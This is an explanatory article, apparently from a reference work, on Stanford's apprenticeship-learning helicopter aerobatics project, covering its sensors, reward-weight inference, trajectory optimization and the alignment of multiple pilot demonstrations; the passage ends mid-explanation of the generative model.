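# Stanford's autonomous helicopter aerobatics, learned from pilot demonstrations (2006–2010)

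## What did the Stanford helicopters do, and why was it hard?

The Stanford autonomous helicopter project, a research effort at Stanford University, flew model helicopters through aerobatics under computer control. Its members built the controllers using recorded flights by expert pilots, an approach they called apprenticeship learning. Andrew Ng, a professor of computer science, led the group, which included the doctoral students Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Morgan Quigley and Timothy Hunter. The main aerobatic flights took place between 2006 and 2008, and the journal article that brings the work together appeared in 2010.

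In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng list the maneuvers that their helicopters were the first to fly autonomously. These include continuous flips and rolls in place, loops, tic-tocs, hurricanes, landings without engine power, and chaos, which many pilots consider the hardest maneuver of all. The helicopters also flew two complete airshows. The first is a rapid sequence that opens with a split-S and a snap roll, continues with loops, stall-turns, a hurricane, flips, rolls and a tic-toc, and ends in an upside-down hover. The helicopters did not pause between repetitions of a maneuver either, so the controllers had to correct their errors while the helicopter was still tumbling, rather than during a few seconds of hovering between flips.

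With the finished method, the group could teach a helicopter a new maneuver in less than an hour.

### The aircraft and the equipment on the ground

The group flew two competition-class aerobatic model helicopters that hobbyists can buy as kits. The XCell Tempest is 135 cm long and weighs 5.10 kg. The later Synergy N9 is 138 cm long and weighs 4.85 kg. Each has a two-stroke engine and main rotor blades 72 cm long, and the group's instruments added 0.44 kg. The N9 suits extreme aerobatics better because its center of gravity is closer to the rotor and its better-cooled engine can sustain more power. Its fuel tank is also directly under the center of gravity, so the balance does not shift as the fuel burns.

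The flight computer was an ordinary Dell workstation on the ground, with two gigabytes of memory. It received measurements by radio from a small sensor package on the helicopter. The package held accelerometers, gyroscopes (which measure rotation rates) and magnetometers (which sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field). From these readings, the computer could estimate the helicopter's rotation and acceleration well, but its position poorly. For upright flight, the group used a satellite positioning receiver accurate to about 2 cm. The receiver worked only while its antenna faced the sky, so it was unsuitable for aerobatics, in which the helicopter was often upside down. For those flights, two or more cameras at known positions on the ground tracked the helicopter, and the computer triangulated its position five times a second, to within about 25 cm at a distance of 40 m. A helicopter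 moving at 5 m/s travels a meter between two such measurements, so the computer needed the inertial sensors to track its motion in between. It used an extended Kalman filter to combine all the readings, a standard method that weighs each noisy measurement against a prediction of how the object should have moved.

The computer sent commands back up to the helicopter through a standard hobby transmitter, using a port that instructors normally use to train student pilots. A human safety pilot held the transmitter, which sent the computer's commands only while the pilot held down a particular switch, and otherwise sent the pilot's own. Oremus (2008), in *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*, describes a day when the group needed this arrangement because shifting clouds made the tracking camera lose sight of the helicopter. The researchers took back control and landed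 it.

A second radio receiver on the ground picked up the commands sent to the helicopter, so when the pilot was flying, the computer could log the pilot's control inputs alongside its estimates of the helicopter's motion. Such a log is called a demonstration, and the group based all its later work on demonstrations.

According to the project's Stanford web page, its pilots were Mark Diel (January to November 2003), Benedict Tse (November 2003 to November 2006) and Garett Oku (from November 2006 onward). Tse also worked on the electronics, and Oku also built helicopters.

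### Four controls and one direction of thrust

A helicopter pilot has four controls. Two of them are the cyclic controls, which vary the pitch of the main rotor blades in the course of each revolution, so that the rotor pulls harder on one side than on the other. One cyclic control tips the helicopter forward or backward and the other tips it left or right. The third control acts on the tail rotor and turns the helicopter about its vertical axis. On the Stanford aircraft this control set a desired turning rate, and a small gyroscope system on board adjusted the tail rotor to hold it. The fourth, the collective, changes the pitch of the main rotor blades by the same amount all the way round and so changes the total thrust. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the cyclic inputs, $u_4$ is the collective and $\theta$ is the blade's position in its rotation, the blade's pitch angle follows

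$$u_4 + u_1 \sin\theta + u_2 \cos\theta .$$

A governor keeps the engine at constant speed, which leaves blade pitch as the means of adjusting thrust.

The collective can also go negative, which makes the rotor blow air upward relative to the helicopter instead of downward. When the helicopter is upside down, negative collective therefore pushes it toward the sky, which is how a model helicopter can hover inverted. Gavrilets (2003), in *Autonomous Aerobatic Maneuvering of Miniature Helicopters*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that a pilot who rolls a helicopter through a full turn moves the collective roughly as the cosine of the bank angle. The thrust is normal when the helicopter is upright, about zero at 90 degrees, where it would only push the aircraft sideways, and negative but of similar size when the helicopter is inverted.

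Most full-size helicopters cannot do this, because their blades and rotor hubs are too flexible to bear the reversed load. Small helicopters are also more agile. Gavrilets explains that as an aircraft shrinks, its rotor thrust falls with the third power of its size, but its resistance to rotation falls with the fifth. Some model helicopters can also produce two or three times their own weight in thrust. They can tumble very quickly, so their controllers must react quickly too.

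### The maneuvers

In a flip, the helicopter turns 360 degrees about its left-right axis while staying in place. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) describe the steps in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. The helicopter starts in a hover and pitches forward until it is vertical. Its thrust is then horizontal, so it cannot stop itself from falling. Once it is fully inverted, it must use negative collective to regain the lost height while it keeps rotating to upright. A roll works the same way about the nose-to-tail axis.

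A funnel is a circle that the helicopter flies sideways, with its tail (or, in the other version, its nose) toward the center and its body tilted steeply, so that the body sweeps out the surface of a cone. The tilt follows from simple mechanics. The vertical part of the thrust $T$ has to carry the weight, $T\cos\theta = mg$, and the horizontal part has to bend the path into a circle, $T\sin\theta = mv^2/r$. Dividing one by the other gives

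$$\theta = \arctan\frac{v^2}{rg}.$$

In 2006, the group flew at 5.3 m/s in a circle with a 5 m radius, which makes the angle 30 degrees. A hurricane is a fast funnel flown backward.

In a tic-toc, the helicopter hangs with its tail toward the ground and pitches rapidly back and forth like the arm of a metronome, by about 30 degrees according to a Stanford University research overview. Pitch, thrust, height and sideways motion all depend on one another during the maneuver. The group repeatedly tried to specify by hand a tic-toc trajectory that the helicopter could fly, but never succeeded.

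In a maneuver called chaos, the helicopter flips over and over in place while it spins about its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. In a proper chaos, the orientation changes smoothly and never seems to repeat, but human pilots tend to fall into a rhythm that locks the two motions together.

Autorotation is an emergency procedure for landing a helicopter that has lost engine power. The pilot lets the helicopter descend so that air rushing up through the blades keeps the rotor turning. If the rotor slows too much, the pilot loses control. Just above the ground, the pilot tilts the nose up to slow the descent, a move called the flare. The energy left in the rotor must then cushion the touchdown. In the Stanford tests, the engine dropped to idle, which disengaged the clutch and left the rotor spinning freely. The helicopter landed gently on all 25 attempts.

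### Why helicopters are difficult to control

Helicopters are unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow unless somebody corrects them. A computer therefore can't copy a human flight just by recording the pilot's stick movements and playing them back. Gavrilets considered this for the MIT helicopter and concluded that it could not give consistent results, because disturbances would send each run along a different path. Coates told Oremus that even the fuel makes a difference, because the helicopter gets lighter as the tank empties. A controller has to adjust the controls in response to what the helicopter is doing.

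A helicopter can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, but the pilot has only four controls for these six kinds of motion. The main rotor pushes only along its own axis, so no control can push the helicopter directly sideways. If it has drifted to the left, it must tilt to the right, accelerate, level out, and then tilt the other way to stop. During a flip, the direction of thrust keeps changing, and the rotor may be unable to correct a position error that it could have corrected a quarter of a second earlier. The controller therefore has to plan ahead and accept some error in one quantity to reduce it in another.

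The air around the helicopter also made its motion hard to predict. A hovering helicopter pushes a column of air downward, and its blades turn inside that moving air. As it speeds up, it leaves the column behind, the blades meet undisturbed air, and the same collective setting produces more lift. During aerobatics, the helicopter may fall back into its own wake or fly through it upside down. The Stanford aircraft had no wind sensor or other instrument to measure these effects. Abbeel and colleagues report that a textbook model can predict the motion of most fixed-wing aircraft from their dimensions and specifications, but that no such model exists for helicopters. Their own first model worked well near level flight, but in some aerobatic maneuvers its predictions of vertical acceleration were off by as much as 3g (three times the acceleration of gravity), an error as large as the accelerations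 the controller had to manage.

The available measurements are noisy because the main rotor turns about 30 times a second and shakes the sensors. A filter can remove the vibration from the signal, but it also delays the signal. In the group's simulations, this delay and the noise in the state estimates hurt control more than anything else they tested.

These difficulties all concern how to fly a given path. Someone also has to specify the path, and one that looks like a good flip on paper may be impossible for any helicopter to follow. Expert pilots can fly a good flip, but they cannot write it down as a list of positions, angles and speeds.

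### What had flown before

By 2006 several groups had helicopters that could autonomously hover, fly nearly level and land using cameras. Aerobatics were much rarer, and apart from one upside-down hover at Stanford, they came from an MIT team led by Eric Feron that included Gavrilets. In late 2001 the team's helicopter, an X-Cell 60, flew an aileron roll, a full turn about the nose-to-tail axis in forward flight. On 12 September 2002 it flew a split-S, rolling onto its back and then pulling through half a loop to end upright and heading the other way. According to the MIT News article *MIT's robotic helicopter autonomously performs new stunt*, programming the split-S and testing it in simulation had taken six months. Stanford's figure of under an hour for a new maneuver is not quite comparable, because it excludes the years spent developing the method. The MIT helicopter later added a hammerhead,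 or stall-turn, in which the aircraft climbs until it has nearly stopped, swings its nose around and dives back the way it came.

The MIT work also began with a human pilot. Gavrilets recorded an expert's maneuvers and saw that the stick movements were close to straight-line ramps, which the pilot started and ended at repeatable angles. In an aileron roll, for example, the pilot starts moving the stick back toward neutral when the helicopter is about 50 degrees short of level. Gavrilets turned these observations into simple programs. The roll program raises the roll rate to 165 degrees per second within 0.3 seconds, holds it until the helicopter has turned 310 degrees, and then brings it back to zero, while feedback loops keep the rotation rates close to those commanded. Autonomous aerobatics therefore drew on pilots' recordings before Stanford's flips, but at MIT, unlike at Stanford, a person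 studied the recordings and wrote the rules.

These maneuvers were also easier to control. The MIT helicopter entered them in forward flight at 12 or 15 m/s, after a brief phase in which the autopilot leveled it, and had two seconds to settle after each one. During the maneuver, the controller tracked rotation rates but not position, and the helicopter lost 30 m of height in the split-S. Gavrilets notes that strong wind could make the end point quite uncertain. That is acceptable for a single pass through open sky, but it would not be for twenty flips on one spot, because the drift from each flip would carry over into the next.

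Stanford's own earlier contribution was the upside-down hover, in December 2003. That is a steady condition, in which the controller can treat the helicopter's behavior as roughly constant. The project page dates its videos, and from these dates the sequence of the later flights is clear:

| Date | Flight or publication |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | Inverted hover |
| November 2006 | Flips, rolls, tail-in and nose-in funnels |
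| June 2007 | Flips and rolls from a single demonstration |
| September 2007 | Flips and tic-tocs from several demonstrations |
| November 2007 | First airshow; chaos |
| May 2008 | Autorotation landing |
| June 2008 | Second airshow |
| June 2010 | Journal article |

The first airshow came only a year after the first flips. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) reported the autorotation landings within the year, but the group first explained in print how it had flown the chaos maneuver in the 2010 article, more than two years after the flight.

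### The terms of the problem

The group's papers use the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to maximize total reward over time. The *state* describes the helicopter at one moment. In most of the Stanford work it consists of twelve numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. An *action* is a setting of the four controls. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The rule may change from one moment of the maneuver to the next.

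A *dynamics model* is a function that predicts the next state from the present state and the action. With a model, a computer can try out policies in simulation, where crashes cost nothing. A *reward function* gives a numerical score to each state and action, and so specifies what counts as good flying. Usually it measures deviations from a *target trajectory*, the sequence of states and controls that the helicopter ought to fly. A much simplified version might be

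$$R = -\left(w_1\,e_{\text{position}}^2 + w_2\,e_{\text{orientation}}^2 + w_3\,e_{\text{controls}}^2\right),$$

where the first two errors are distances from the target and the third is the change in the controls since the previous step. The numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the *reward weights*. They matter because the errors compete. Suppose that a gust pushes a hovering helicopter off its spot. If the weight on orientation is very large, the best policy keeps the helicopter level and lets it drift away. If the weight on position is very large, the best policy tilts the helicopter hard, perhaps dangerously so, to get it back.

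Given a model and a reward function, finding a good policy $\pi$ is a matter of computation. The task is to maximize the expected total reward over the $H$ time steps of the flight,

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s(t),u(t)) \;\middle|\; \pi\right],$$

where $s(t)$ is the state and $u(t)$ the action at time $t$.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an expert's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng had published a method of this kind in 2004, using simulated highway driving as the example. They assumed that the driver was maximizing a weighted sum of known features, and their algorithm looked for weights that would make the computer's driving match the driver's. The algorithm might never find the driver's true weights, but Abbeel and Ng proved that the resulting policy would score nearly as well as the driver under those weights.

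*Apprenticeship learning* is the broader term for any use of an expert's demonstrations to produce a controller. Demonstrations show how the helicopter responds to the controls, which helps in fitting a dynamics model. They also provide a path that a real helicopter has flown, which can be used to build a target trajectory, and some evidence of which errors the pilot tolerates or corrects, which can guide the choice of reward weights. Another form, *behavioral cloning*, skips these steps and learns a direct mapping from states to the pilot's actions. The Stanford group did not use behavioral cloning for its aerobatics. For the flips and rolls of November 2006, it used the pilot's flights to fit a dynamics model and guide the choice of reward weights, and it wrote the target trajectories by hand.

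## How were the first flips and rolls flown in 2006?

In 2006, the group combined its hand-written target trajectories with a single nonlinear dynamics model, which it used for the entire trajectory (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, 2008). For the flips and rolls, the group fitted this baseline model to five minutes of flight in which the pilot swept each of the four controls back and forth. The pilot stayed upright because the sensors were much less accurate upside down. The data therefore included no inverted flight, but the first version of the model was still accurate enough for designing the flip controller.

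The target trajectory was a bigger problem. Coates, Abbeel and Ng name two requirements for a flip's target in an earlier abstract, *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*: it has to look like a flip and be consistent with the helicopter's dynamics. The ideal flip, a full rotation on one spot, is easy to write down, but no helicopter can fly it, because a helicopter falls while it is vertical. Any object drops about 1.2 m in half a second of free fall.

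If no helicopter can fly the target trajectory exactly, the controller has to depart from it somewhere, and the reward weights determine where. Depending on the weights, it may give up height, let the rotation lag, or move the controls violently to save both. This probably explains why Abbeel and colleagues found, as they reported in the 2010 article, that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked once they had targets that a helicopter could very nearly fly. With hand-written targets, such a range often did not work, so the group needed good weights in 2006.

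### The 2004 algorithm for inferring reward weights

Two of the group's members already had a method for finding the reward weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from the observation that people can often do a task well without being able to state its reward function. Abbeel and Ng write that they could both drive, but neither could confidently say how to weigh a safe following distance against a preference for the middle lane. Engineers usually adjust such weights until the behavior looks right, but Abbeel and Ng wanted to compute them from a demonstration.

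The reward that they assume, a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, is

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w\cdot\phi(s).$$

The driving simulator had 15 features. Five recorded which lane or shoulder the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. The designer supplies the features, and only the weights $w$ are unknown.

The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are the totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average,

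$$\mu(\pi) = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later moments count for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations, $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Suppose now that a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. For any weight vector of length 1 or less,

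$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \le \epsilon .$$

The policy then scores within $\epsilon$ of the expert under every such set of weights, including the expert's own, so nobody has to identify the expert's weights. The policy only has to match the expert's feature expectations, which one can estimate by adding up the features along the demonstrations.

The algorithm for matching them is a loop:

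1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, $t = \max_{\|w\|\le 1}\,\min_j\, w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu^{(j)})$.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

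Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning. Choosing the reward with the largest margin also helps rule out a trivial answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, as Ge points out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides with the same title as the paper. But a zero reward also gives the expert a margin of zero, so the search rejects it whenever another reward gives a larger margin.

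When the loop stops, for any allowable weights, at least one policy on the list scores no more than $\epsilon$ below the expert. At least one policy must therefore be nearly as good as the expert under the expert's true weights, but the method does not identify which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person examine the policies and choose. They also give an automatic alternative, in which the computer picks one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average over many runs matches the expert's feature expectations.

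Abbeel and Ng tested the method on driving by demonstrating five styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. After 30 iterations, they inspected the policies and selected one for each style. The selected policies reproduced all five styles. In the nice style, for example, the demonstrator's feature expectation for the right lane was 0.598 and the learned policy's was 0.604. The learned weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one. There was no true reward to score these policies against, so the evidence is the match in features and how the driving looked.

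They also proved how many demonstrations are enough. If $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, the number is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With 24 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible score and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a worst-case figure of about 33,000 demonstrations. In the driving tests, one demonstration per style was enough. Anyone applying the algorithm to a real helicopter with a handful of recorded flights would be relying on it to work in practice, because the theorem wouldn't guarantee success with so few.

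### A two-feature example

The following invented numbers show how the loop behaves on a hovering helicopter. Suppose there are only two features, the total squared position error over a flight and the total squared change in the controls. The pilot scores 4 on position error and 1 on control changes. The first computer policy holds its position more tightly than the pilot, scoring 2, but it does so by jerking the controls, scoring 9 on control changes.

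With only one policy on the list, the weights that most favor the pilot point from the policy's numbers to the pilot's, $(4-2,\;1-9) = (2,-8)$. Scaled to length 1, they are $(0.24,\,-0.97)$. The weight on control changes is strongly negative, as it should be, but the weight on position error is positive because the pilot had more position error than the policy. The best policy for this reward keeps the controls still and lets the helicopter drift as far as it can. Suppose it accumulates a position error of 30 and no control changes.

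The loop then has two policies to compare with the pilot. The pilot outscores both by the largest margin when the weights are $(-0.31,\,-0.95)$, which penalize both features and count control changes about three times as heavily as position error.

| Invented example | Position error | Control changes | Score, first weights | Score, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 4 | 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
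| Jerky policy | 2 | 9 | −8.2 | −9.2 |
| Drifting policy | 30 | 0 | +7.3 | −9.2 |

The weights are sensible after two rounds, but before that the loop produces a controller that flies off the field. This controller was necessary, because comparing it with the pilot corrected the sign of the position weight. Producing such a controller is harmless in a driving simulator, but not with a real helicopter. The automatic mixing step is also poorly suited to aircraft, since a mixture of policies can match the pilot on average even though some of them would crash.

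### What the group did instead

The group's reward function for the real helicopter was a weighted sum of 24 squared features. They covered the errors in position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate relative to the target trajectory, the control inputs, the change in each control since the previous step, and a running total of past errors. The 2004 paper had also used a weighted sum of features, but most of the features now measured deviation from a trajectory the group had specified. Squared features suited the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard way to compute a controller when the dynamics are linear and the penalties are quadratic.

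To set the 24 weights, the group recorded a flight by the pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm. In the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues report that the weights it produced along the way were often unsafe to fly, but they do not explain why. LQR does not accept rewards that put a positive weight on an error, as in the invented example, so the problem may have been something else, such as penalizing some errors far too little.

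The group therefore still compared the controller's features with the pilot's, as the algorithm does, but set the weights by hand instead of calculating them. Its members flew a controller, adjusted the weights of the features that differed most from the pilot's, and repeated the process. In the invented example, a person would see that the controller had a value of 9 for control changes against the pilot's 1, and would raise that penalty. No one would reward position error, so the drifting policy would never arise.

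Abbeel and colleagues write that the procedure still converged in a small number of iterations. In the 2004 paper, convergence means that the margin has fallen to $\epsilon$. They report no such margin for the hand-adjusted weights in the 2006 paper, so convergence there presumably means that the helicopter flew well enough for the group to stop. The guarantees in the 2004 paper don't apply to weights that a person chose.

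For the flip, the group first spent about an hour setting the weights by hand, until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. That controller oscillated on the real helicopter. The pilot's flips had no oscillation, so the group increased the penalty for changing the controls between consecutive steps, which produced the final flip controller. The group then used the same weights for the roll.

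In this account, the pilot influenced the flip's reward function only through one correction to one kind of penalty. The correction was useful, since a controller that oscillates in flight is poor even if it does well in simulation. But the group had done the earlier hour of tuning in the simulator, and it could probably have noticed the helicopter shaking without a pilot's flight.

### Planning the large control movements in advance

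The penalty on control changes had been in the design for a reason. In early tests without it, the controllers switched rapidly between low and high settings and flew badly. The simplest remedy is to penalize

$$(u_t - u_{t-1})^2,$$

where $u_t$ is the control setting at step $t$. This worked well for the funnels, in which the controls hardly need to move once the helicopter is circling. A flip is different. The collective has to go from positive to negative and back on every turn, within a second or so, and a heavy penalty on control changes discourages exactly that movement. A light penalty allows it, but also allows the jitter.

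To get around this, the group designed each controller in two phases. In the first, they computed the maneuver in a simulation without noise or wind, which gave a sequence of control settings $\bar u_0, \bar u_1, \dots$ that would be best if nothing went wrong. This sequence is *open-loop*, meaning it doesn't respond to what the helicopter actually does. On its own it would fail within moments, as any recording of stick movements would.

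In the second phase, the computer designed the feedback controller that would really fly. Its output was no longer the control setting itself but a correction $v_t$ to the plan, so that

$$u_t = \bar u_t + v_t ,$$

and the penalty applied to changes in the correction, $(v_t - v_{t-1})^2$. Suppose that the plan moves the collective from +0.5 to −0.5 between two steps (again, invented numbers). The original penalty charges $(-0.5-0.5)^2 = 1$ for this, before multiplying by the weight. The new penalty charges nothing as long as the correction stays the same. If the controller adds a sudden correction of 0.2 on top, it pays $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The helicopter could therefore make large planned movements freely while the controller still had to respond smoothly to gusts and errors.

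The first phase also helped specify the flip. The helicopter could not fly the hand-written target, so the planning step found the closest flight that was feasible according to the baseline model, with closeness measured by the reward weights.

### Making the optimization converge

That planning step failed at first. Helicopter dynamics are nonlinear, so LQR does not apply directly. The group's method approximates the dynamics as linear around a trajectory, solves the resulting LQR problem, simulates the new controller, and repeats the process around the simulated trajectory. The 2006 paper calls this differential dynamic programming, and the 2010 article corrects the name to Gauss–Newton LQR.

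The method needs a starting trajectory, and the group used the target. For the flips and rolls, the target was too far from anything the helicopter could fly. The computer designed its first controller using a linear approximation of the dynamics that held only near the target. When it simulated this controller with the full model, the helicopter immediately strayed into states where the approximation was wrong and the controller was unstable. The simulated flight was therefore a useless starting point for the next round, and the procedure never converged.

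The group solved this by changing the model. It began with imaginary dynamics under which the helicopter follows the target almost automatically, and then moved step by step to the true ones. If $f(s_t,u_t)$ is the next state according to the baseline model and $s^*_{t+1}$ is the next state on the target trajectory, the altered model is

$$s_{t+1} = \alpha\, s^*_{t+1} + (1-\alpha)\, f(s_t,u_t).$$

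The computer started with $\alpha = 0.999$ and lowered it to zero over successive rounds. At 0.999, if the baseline model puts the helicopter a meter from the target after one step, the altered model puts it a millimeter away. Any reasonable controller succeeds with the altered model, and the simulated flight stays where the linear approximation is good. Each reduction in $\alpha$ changes the problem only slightly, so the previous round's solution is still a good starting point. When $\alpha$ reaches zero, the altered model is identical to the baseline model, so the simulated flight obeys the baseline model.

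This technique of solving an easy problem and deforming it into a hard one is called *continuation* in mathematics. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues say they know of no guarantee about the quality of the solution it finds here, but that it worked very well in their experiments. They kept using it after they gave up hand-written targets.

### The funnels

The clearest measurements from 2006 come from the tail-in funnel, flown at 5.3 m/s with a radius of 5 m. The helicopter was meant to speed up along the circle at 0.8 m/s², fly the funnel, and then slow down. The flight lasted 80 seconds.

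Over twelve circuits, the root mean square (RMS) error was 1.5 m in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep up this accuracy for one or two circuits at most. They call repeatability the defining quality of a funnel, since the helicopter should pass through the same points on every lap. By that standard the computer did better, but the comparison rests on the group's judgment of what pilots can do, because the paper does not report measured errors for the pilot's own funnels. The achievement was keeping the error from growing from lap to lap, since 1.5 m is not small on a circle of 5 m radius.

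The first controllers flew the funnels poorly, even though the group had fitted the model to recordings of the pilot flying funnels as well as to the control sweeps. Getting them right took two more rounds of adding data from the autonomous flights and refitting the model.

The controllers also had to account for past orientation errors. Wind or a flaw in the model can hold a helicopter slightly off its intended heading, and a controller that responds only to the present error may never correct this. The group therefore penalized the sum of orientation errors over time, reducing the influence of each error by 1% per control step. At ten steps per second, an error loses half its influence in about seven seconds. Without this penalty for heading, the heading error in the funnels rose to between 20 and 40 degrees, and the controllers often failed entirely. A large heading error makes the linear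 approximation less accurate, so the controls become less suitable and the error grows further. Adding up position errors in the same way did not help, and giving that sum more weight often made the controllers unstable.

The 2006 paper shows the flips and rolls in sequences of photographs and refers to videos, but gives no error figures for them. In the 2010 article, Abbeel and colleagues rated the early funnels as expert-level and the early flips and rolls as novice-level, though reliable.

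The group had used the same kind of model, reward function and optimization for funnels and flips. The difference probably lies in how well a person can write the target by hand. In a funnel, speed and tilt stay constant, and a line of trigonometry gives the angle at which the forces balance. In a flip, both keep changing, and the height the helicopter loses while vertical depends on how fast it rotates and how hard it was climbing beforehand. The group's hand-written target left out these effects, which the pilot handled in every flip.

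## How was the pilot's intended flight inferred from imperfect ones?

A recording of the pilot's flip contains the effects that the hand-written target left out, so the simplest fix is to use that recording as the target trajectory. By June 2007 the group had flown flips and rolls learned from a single demonstration.

In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had already used demonstration to teach a robot arm to swing up a pendulum. Copying the demonstrated motion was not enough, so their system learned a model of the task and a reward function, and used these to plan its own motion. In their earlier abstract, Coates and colleagues called this the work most similar to their own, but noted that it took the desired trajectory from only one demonstration. A controller that learns from one flight can at best repeat that flight, so the expert would have to fly it nearly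 perfectly.

No pilot flies aerobatics perfectly, but a pilot who repeats a maneuver makes somewhat different mistakes each time. One flip drifts north, and the next loses too much height in its second half. Coates, Abbeel and Ng reasoned that several flawed flights could together reveal the flight the pilot was attempting. According to the university's announcement, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), the group's working definition of flying well was whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow. The algorithm they published that year differs slightly from this definition, because it estimates what the pilot was trying to do.

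### Why a plain average fails

Coates and colleagues give two reasons why averaging the recordings moment by moment does not work, even though averaging ought to cancel mistakes that differ from flight to flight. The first is that a pilot never flies a routine at exactly the same pace twice, so at a given second the helicopter may be in the middle of a roll in one recording and still approaching it in another.

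In this example with invented numbers, a pilot flies the same short routine twice. The routine includes one full roll, which the pilot reaches two seconds later on the second flight. The table gives the roll rate in degrees per second at half-second intervals. Both flights are level before the first row.

| Time (s) | First flight | Second flight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
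| 2.5 | 360 | 0 | 180 |
| 3.0 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 360 | 180 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each real flight the helicopter turns through $(180+360+180)\times 0.5 = 360$ degrees in one brisk movement, but the average has two slow half-rolls with a pause between them. At 3.5 seconds the averaged helicopter has turned 180 degrees and stopped upside down, while in both real flights it was upright. Both recordings have positive collective at that moment, which is correct for an upright helicopter, so the averaged collective is positive too. But positive collective pushes an inverted helicopter toward the ground. With enough thrust to hover, the helicopter would accelerate downward at twice the rate of free fall.

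Moving the second recording forward by two seconds would fix this example. In a real flight, though, the pilot's pace varies throughout, so no single shift lines up everything. Listgarten, Neal and colleagues had the same difficulty in *Multiple Alignment of Continuous Time Series* with recordings of ten people speaking the same sentence. Shifting each recording and stretching it by a constant factor did not line up the sentences.

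The second problem remains even when the timing is perfect. An average of several flights may not obey the helicopter's dynamics. For example, at the same point of a maneuver, the helicopter might lean 30 degrees to the left in one flight and 30 degrees to the right in another, while holding its height in both. At that tilt, it needs a thrust of $mg/\cos 30^\circ \approx 1.15\,mg$. Averaging the two flights gives a level helicopter at constant height with a thrust of $1.15\,mg$, but a real helicopter with that tilt and thrust would climb about three quarters of a meter in the first second. The averaged controls do not produce the averaged states, so the average would be another target that no helicopter could fly, like those of 2006.

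*On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot* (Calinon, Guenter and Billard, 2007) combined several demonstrations by describing the recorded movements with a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and computing a general trajectory from the mixture. Coates and colleagues point out that this approach does not consider the robot's dynamics. That probably matters less for a humanoid, whose motors can hold an arm on almost any reasonable path, than for a helicopter, which can push in only one direction.

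### A model of how the recordings arose

The group used a *generative model*, a description of how the recordings could have arisen, by partly random steps, from something unrecorded, in this case the flight that the pilot intended. With such a model, one can use the rules of probability to work backward from the recordings to the most likely intended flight.

Let $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_{T-1}$ be this hidden trajectory. Each $z_t$ holds the helicopter's state and the four control settings at one moment. There are $M$ recorded demonstrations, and entry $j$ of demonstration $k$, written $y^k_j$, also holds a state and the controls.

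The hidden trajectory has to follow the helicopter's dynamics, at least roughly:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \omega^{(z)}_t .$$

Here $f$ is the baseline model, $\beta_t$ is a correction to it, and $\omega^{(z)}_t$ is Gaussian noise, as is every other $\omega$ below. Each control is predicted to keep its previous value, plus noise. The equation makes results like the averaged roll very improbable, because an inverted helicopter that holds its height on positive collective would need a huge noise term at every step.

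The correction $\beta_t$, which the papers call the bias, allows for the baseline model's large errors in aerobatics. Without it, the equation would pull the hidden trajectory toward false physics. The group used one bias term for each acceleration that the baseline model predicts, and assumed that the bias changes only slowly:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \omega^{(\beta)}_t .$$

To measure the bias, the computer uses the baseline model to predict each entry of a recorded demonstration from the previous one, then subtracts the prediction from the actual entry. The difference, $y^k_j - f(y^k_{j-1})$, is a noisy measurement of the bias. If the helicopter falls faster than predicted at the same point of a loop in every recording, it has to fall faster than predicted there in the hidden trajectory too.

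A third equation connects the hidden trajectory to the recordings:

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \omega^{(y)}_j .$$

Each entry of a demonstration is the hidden trajectory's value at some moment $\tau^k_j$, plus a drift $\delta^k_j$ and noise. The noise includes both sensor error and the pilot's imperfect flying.

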